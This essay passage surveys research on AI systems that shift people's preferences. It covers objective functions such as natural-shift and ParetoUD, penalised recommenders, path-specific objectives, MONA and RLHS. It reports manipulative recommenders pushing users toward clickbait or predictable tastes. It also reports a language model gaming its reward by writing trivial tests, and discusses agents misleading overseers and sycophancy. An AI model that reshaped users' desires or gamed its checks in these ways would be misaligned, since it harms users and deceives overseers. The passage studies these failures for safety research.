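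Hibbard thought people would regard it as a catastrophe if AI systems ran the world "to serve our old values", and asked whether anyone would want the prejudices of past centuries to govern the present. To avoid this lock-in, his AI would relearn people's values periodically, perhaps at every step. Carroll and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because if the AI has kept Bob in the influenced state, he will ask to stay there each time it relearns his values. Relearning also picks up any changes the AI has caused, along with those people made for themselves.

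Language models can keep relying on people's old preferences even when nobody has made that their objective. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested 25 models on users whose preferences change over time. All 25 were less accurate about changed preferences than unchanged ones, and when they were wrong, they chose the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors were spread evenly across the wrong answers. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 52.8%, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing.

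Training on a user's replies can help a model keep up with changes in the user's preferences. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trained a model on a simulated user's replies and reversed the user's taste after 250 interactions, for example from concise and casual answers to detailed and professional ones. The model quickly adapted. But a model that adapts to every change in a user's preferences will also adapt to the changes it has caused.

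Initial evaluation can also lead an AI to change people for the worse, as with Derek, the would-be poet. He initially scores a poet's life highly, so the AI motivates him to take it up. Once he is a poet, he scores each further step at −10. The AI goes on encouraging him, and would do so even if he scored each step at −1,000, because those later scores don't enter its total.

The change in Derek's desires is a side effect of giving him what he first wanted and doesn't raise the AI's score, so it is influence but not reshaping. A defender of initial evaluation could say that Derek achieved his greatest ambition, which he held even though it wouldn't make him happy. That is a reasonable defence of helping him start, but a weak one of keeping him at it for the next thirty years.

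### Using the desires people would have had

Natural-shift evaluation tries to avoid lock-in by scoring each step with the desires the person would have had by then if the AI had done nothing:

U = Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | inaction) rₜ(θ)

This applies the counterfactual repair from reward learning one moment at a time. People's desires can now develop, and the AI can't alter the standard it is judged by. But it doesn't help Derek, who would have gone on wanting to be a poet if the AI had left him alone. It also doesn't stop the clickbait recommender. A user who sees only ordinary news keeps trusting the recommendations, and a trusting user scores clickbait higher at every step. The objective counts only that user's scores, not those of the disillusioned user the AI creates, so the AI serves clickbait.

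The desires people would have had can also be worse than the ones they have. Suppose that Sam, left alone, would have become a compulsive gambler by June, but the AI's company happens to prevent this. Natural-shift evaluation still scores the AI's actions in July by the desires Sam would have had as a gambler, which gives the AI a reason to take him to a casino even though he doesn't gamble.

Carroll and colleagues also consider banning influence outright. Their constrained objective maximises real-time reward, Σ rₜ(θₜ), but allows only policies that leave the person's development as it would have been:

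P(θ₀, …, θₙ₋₁ | π) = P(θ₀, …, θₙ₋₁ | inaction)

This protects Bob, but in most of the paper's examples the only optimal policy is to do nothing. Under the same objective, a maths tutor could not make any pupil keener on maths than they would otherwise have become.

The constraint also fails to rule out some reshaping, because it compares probabilities and not individual outcomes. Suppose a child is equally likely, by chance, to come to love the sea or the mountains. An AI that foresaw which one the child would come to love, and always brought about the other, would leave both probabilities at one half. It would satisfy the constraint even though it had determined the child's taste, much as the agent that swaps its rewards at chess is unriggable.

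Myopic evaluation maximises only the score of the next step, rₜ(θₜ). This removes the reward for influence that raises only later scores, but the clickbait recommender shows that influence can still be rewarded when it raises the next score.

### Acting only where every version of the person agrees

The last of Carroll and colleagues' proposals doesn't try to eliminate influence. It permits a policy only if every state of mind the person could reach would score it at least as highly as inaction:

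EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ

Here EU_θ(π) is the expected total score of policy π by the standards of θ. The AI then chooses a permitted policy if no other permitted policy scores higher by the standards of one state of mind without scoring lower by those of another. Carroll and colleagues call this ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguously desirable".

ParetoUD forbids the rewiring machine because the surgery goes against people's original desires. Unlike real-time evaluation, it also forbids a change that the person opposes both before and after it happens.

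The difficulty is the number of possible selves. Here are invented scores for a maths tutor.

| Pupil's state of mind (invented figures) | No tutor | Tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Before any lessons | 5 | 6 |
| After good lessons | 4 | 9 |
| After lessons that put the pupil off maths | 5 | 1 |

The pupil would favour the tutor before the lessons and after good ones. The rule in the third row still forbids the tutoring, because bad lessons could produce a pupil who objects to it. This holds even if this tutor would never teach so badly, since the rule counts every state of mind that any policy could produce. The better an AI is at changing people, the more hypothetical selves can veto its actions, and the less it may do for the actual person. ParetoUD permits only inaction for Bob, and also for Diana, the tired woman whose trainer could nudge her to exercise.

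Unanimity isn't perfectly safe either. Pettigrew's unhappy adoption case would pass, although Carroll and colleagues say that unanimity guarantees that none of the person's selves is harmed. Each self approves of parenthood by its own standard, but none of those standards reflects how much less the person values the life they end up with.

The table lists all eight objectives. The privileged objective uses a single state of mind, θ*, that somebody has chosen as the right standard, such as a person's extrapolated volition.

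| Objective | What the AI maximises or requires | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ rₜ(θₜ) | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final | Σ rₜ(θₙ) | Does so even over a single step |
| Initial | Σ rₜ(θ₀) | Locks people in, and keeps Derek writing |
| Natural-shift | Σ rₜ(θ), averaged over the desires expected under inaction | Serves clickbait, and makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained | Σ rₜ(θₜ), with desires developing as under inaction | Often permits only inaction |
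| Myopic | rₜ(θₜ) for the next step alone | Serves clickbait |
| Privileged | Σ rₜ(θ*) | Somebody must choose θ*, and the AI may still move people away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every reachable θ must accept the result over inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Eight failures don't prove that a ninth objective would fail. But the numbers alone don't distinguish Bob from Diana, so a ninth objective might need more information.

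In Carroll and colleagues' model, people can score the events that accompany a change in their desires, but they can't directly score the change itself. If they could, Bob might object to how he became a conspiracy theorist, while Diana might approve of being nudged. Someone would still have to decide whether to use Bob's opinion from before the change or after it.

Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, since people manage without a theory to help friends whose desires change. They hope AI assistants can make similarly acceptable trade-offs. That hope is reasonable, though a friend usually has less power over somebody's desires than these systems might have, and can't practise on millions of people.

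### Penalising shifts in a recommender

Two years earlier, some of the same researchers had tried the more practical approach of predicting, before deployment, how a recommender would change its users. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to infer the preferences behind users' choices, and how those preferences changed over time, from logs of what users saw and chose. They could then simulate the same users with a new recommender.

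They didn't try to define a bad shift. They instead chose some "safe shifts" that they trusted not to be especially harmful, and measured how far a recommender departed from them:

D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

Here xₜ is the item the user chose, uₜ represents the user's preferences under the recommender, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ represents what they would have been under a safe shift. The product xₜ · uₜ is how much the user values the item. If someone values a video at 9 but would have valued it at 2 under a safe shift, that step adds 7 to the distance.

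The paper uses two kinds of safe shift. In the first, the user's preferences stay as they were at the start. In the second, they develop as they would with a recommender that picks items at random, which roughly approximates having no recommender. The penalised recommender scored each item it chose by adding its value under the user's preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had under random recommendations, and it maximised the total.

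The researchers tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could check. These users drifted towards preferences that they expected the recommender to serve well, and some preferences made their choices more predictable than others. A long-horizon recommender could therefore get more reward by shifting users towards the preferences that made them more predictable.

| Recommender | By preferences at the time | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
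|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-horizon recommender scored 35% worse on the sum than the myopic one, which scored 40% worse than the penalised one. This comparison favours the penalised recommender, because it was trained to maximise the sum. Its loss of engagement is more informative, at 30% relative to the unpenalised long-horizon recommender but only 8% relative to the myopic one.

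Those recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, which would be risky with real people. When trained instead on the neural network's imitation of the users, the penalised recommender still scored 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36. The network ranked the two correctly, but it estimated the manipulative, unpenalised recommender's score at 7.17, more than twice the true figure.

The method penalises any change that isn't on the safe list, so a music service would lose points for giving somebody a lasting love of jazz that random songs wouldn't have produced. It can also miss changes, because the distance depends only on the items a user chose. If a recommender destroyed someone's interest in politics and then showed them cookery videos they had always liked, the penalty could be zero. Carroll and colleagues present the work as a first step, and warn that real people's preferences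 change in more complicated ways than those of their simulated users.

### Ignoring gains that come through a changed person

A penalty has to outweigh what an AI gains by changing people, so it may be simpler to leave that gain out of the objective. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) divide the world into an ordinary part, S, and a "delicate" part, Z. Something is delicate if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to harm deliberately, as with a person's political beliefs.

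An ordinary agent scores an action by all its consequences. A path-specific objective leaves out those that pass through Z. To score an action a, the designers choose a default action, ā, and calculate the total reward as if the agent had done a but the delicate part had developed as it would have under ā:

U(a) = expected total reward given a and Z_ā

In the paper's example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent could push them into a river. An ordinary agent does so. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent has to score the short path as if the person were still standing there, which makes it worthless, so the agent takes the long path. If the person falls into the river by accident, however, the agent takes the short path.

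Under this objective, an AI that serves people's desires is not rewarded for making those desires easier to satisfy, but it still responds if they change for other reasons. It also avoids the worst of lock-in, because it recalculates from the person's current state at each decision. So there is an objective that doesn't reward reshaping in the narrow sense.

The AI can still change people as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with simulated readers who become more interested in whatever topics they see. Path-specific objectives slowed but didn't stop the drift in readers' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Accurate ones caused more, because an accurate recommender keeps showing readers the topics they already like.

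Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the method makes an AI safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people encounter influences from many directions. But if the content someone finds most interesting also radicalises them, a recommender will radicalise them even if it has no incentive to. Farquhar and colleagues think stability is hard to prove.

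The objective has two further drawbacks. Experiments can't reveal how much of an action's value passes through the delicate part, except for effects within a single step, so designers need a simulation or extra assumptions. The objective also ignores good changes. If a pupil's interests are classed as delicate, a tutoring program gets no credit for the extra work the pupil does after coming to enjoy maths.

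### Tests on language models

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) have since tested a related idea on language models in *MONA*, which combines short-sighted training with far-sighted approval. At each step the agent maximises rᴵ + rᴬ, where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. An action that sets up an easy future reward earns nothing extra unless the overseer also thinks it is a good idea.

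In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote a program to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that all had the same answer, which made them easy to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs. Writing trivial tests resembles reshaping desires because the model's first action set the standard for its second, but here the standard was a set of tests, not anyone's desires.

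Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't solve sycophancy, because a flattering reply earns its reward in a single step. The agent also has a reason to mislead the overseer about its current action. If the overseer bases its approval on what actually happened afterwards, the long-term incentive can return. A company that trained its overseer to predict how long users stay would probably bring that incentive back.

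Other researchers have changed when people give feedback or what the feedback covers. In *RLHS* (2025), evaluators judge a chatbot's advice only after seeing a simulation of how it turned out, such as whether a product the user bought meets their requirements. This removes the reward for false promises, but the chatbot could still be rewarded for changing what the user wants. If it talked the user into wanting whatever was in stock, the purchase would meet their requirements and the feedback would be good.

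*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) describes training that rewards a model for succeeding at its task and penalises deception over a whole conversation, tracking the listener's beliefs throughout. A similar penalty for changing desires would be harder to design. A belief can be compared with the facts, but there is no equally simple way to check a new desire, such as a love of lying on the ground.

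Sharma and colleagues examined what happens when developers select replies more and more strongly by a preference model's scores. The model did not strongly favor replies that take decisions away from users. They still doubt that standard training is enough if its data mostly record how satisfied users were at the time, and they suggest preference models that also reward replies for leaving people more in control of their lives.

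### Putting the standard into words

Developers can also write their standard as a rule instead of a formula and have another AI use it to judge replies. Farquhar and colleagues mention AI judges of this kind as one possible source of approval. A rule that an assistant may influence people only in ways they would endorse on reflection could distinguish Bob from Diana, because the judge can consider facts that the numbers leave out.

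Whoever writes the rule must still decide whether to count Alice's reflection as she was when she first asked for help or as she is after a month of soothing. The judge would also need to see the whole month of replies, because each one alone might change her too little to be objectionable.

Developers could also ask Alice instead of guessing. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a language model to lead people through a dialogue about their values, on the view that people often form preferences by reflecting on them. Such a dialogue could give the judge a considered statement of what Alice wants from her assistant and which changes she would welcome. But the questions could influence her answers, so it would be better if the assistant being judged didn't ask them.
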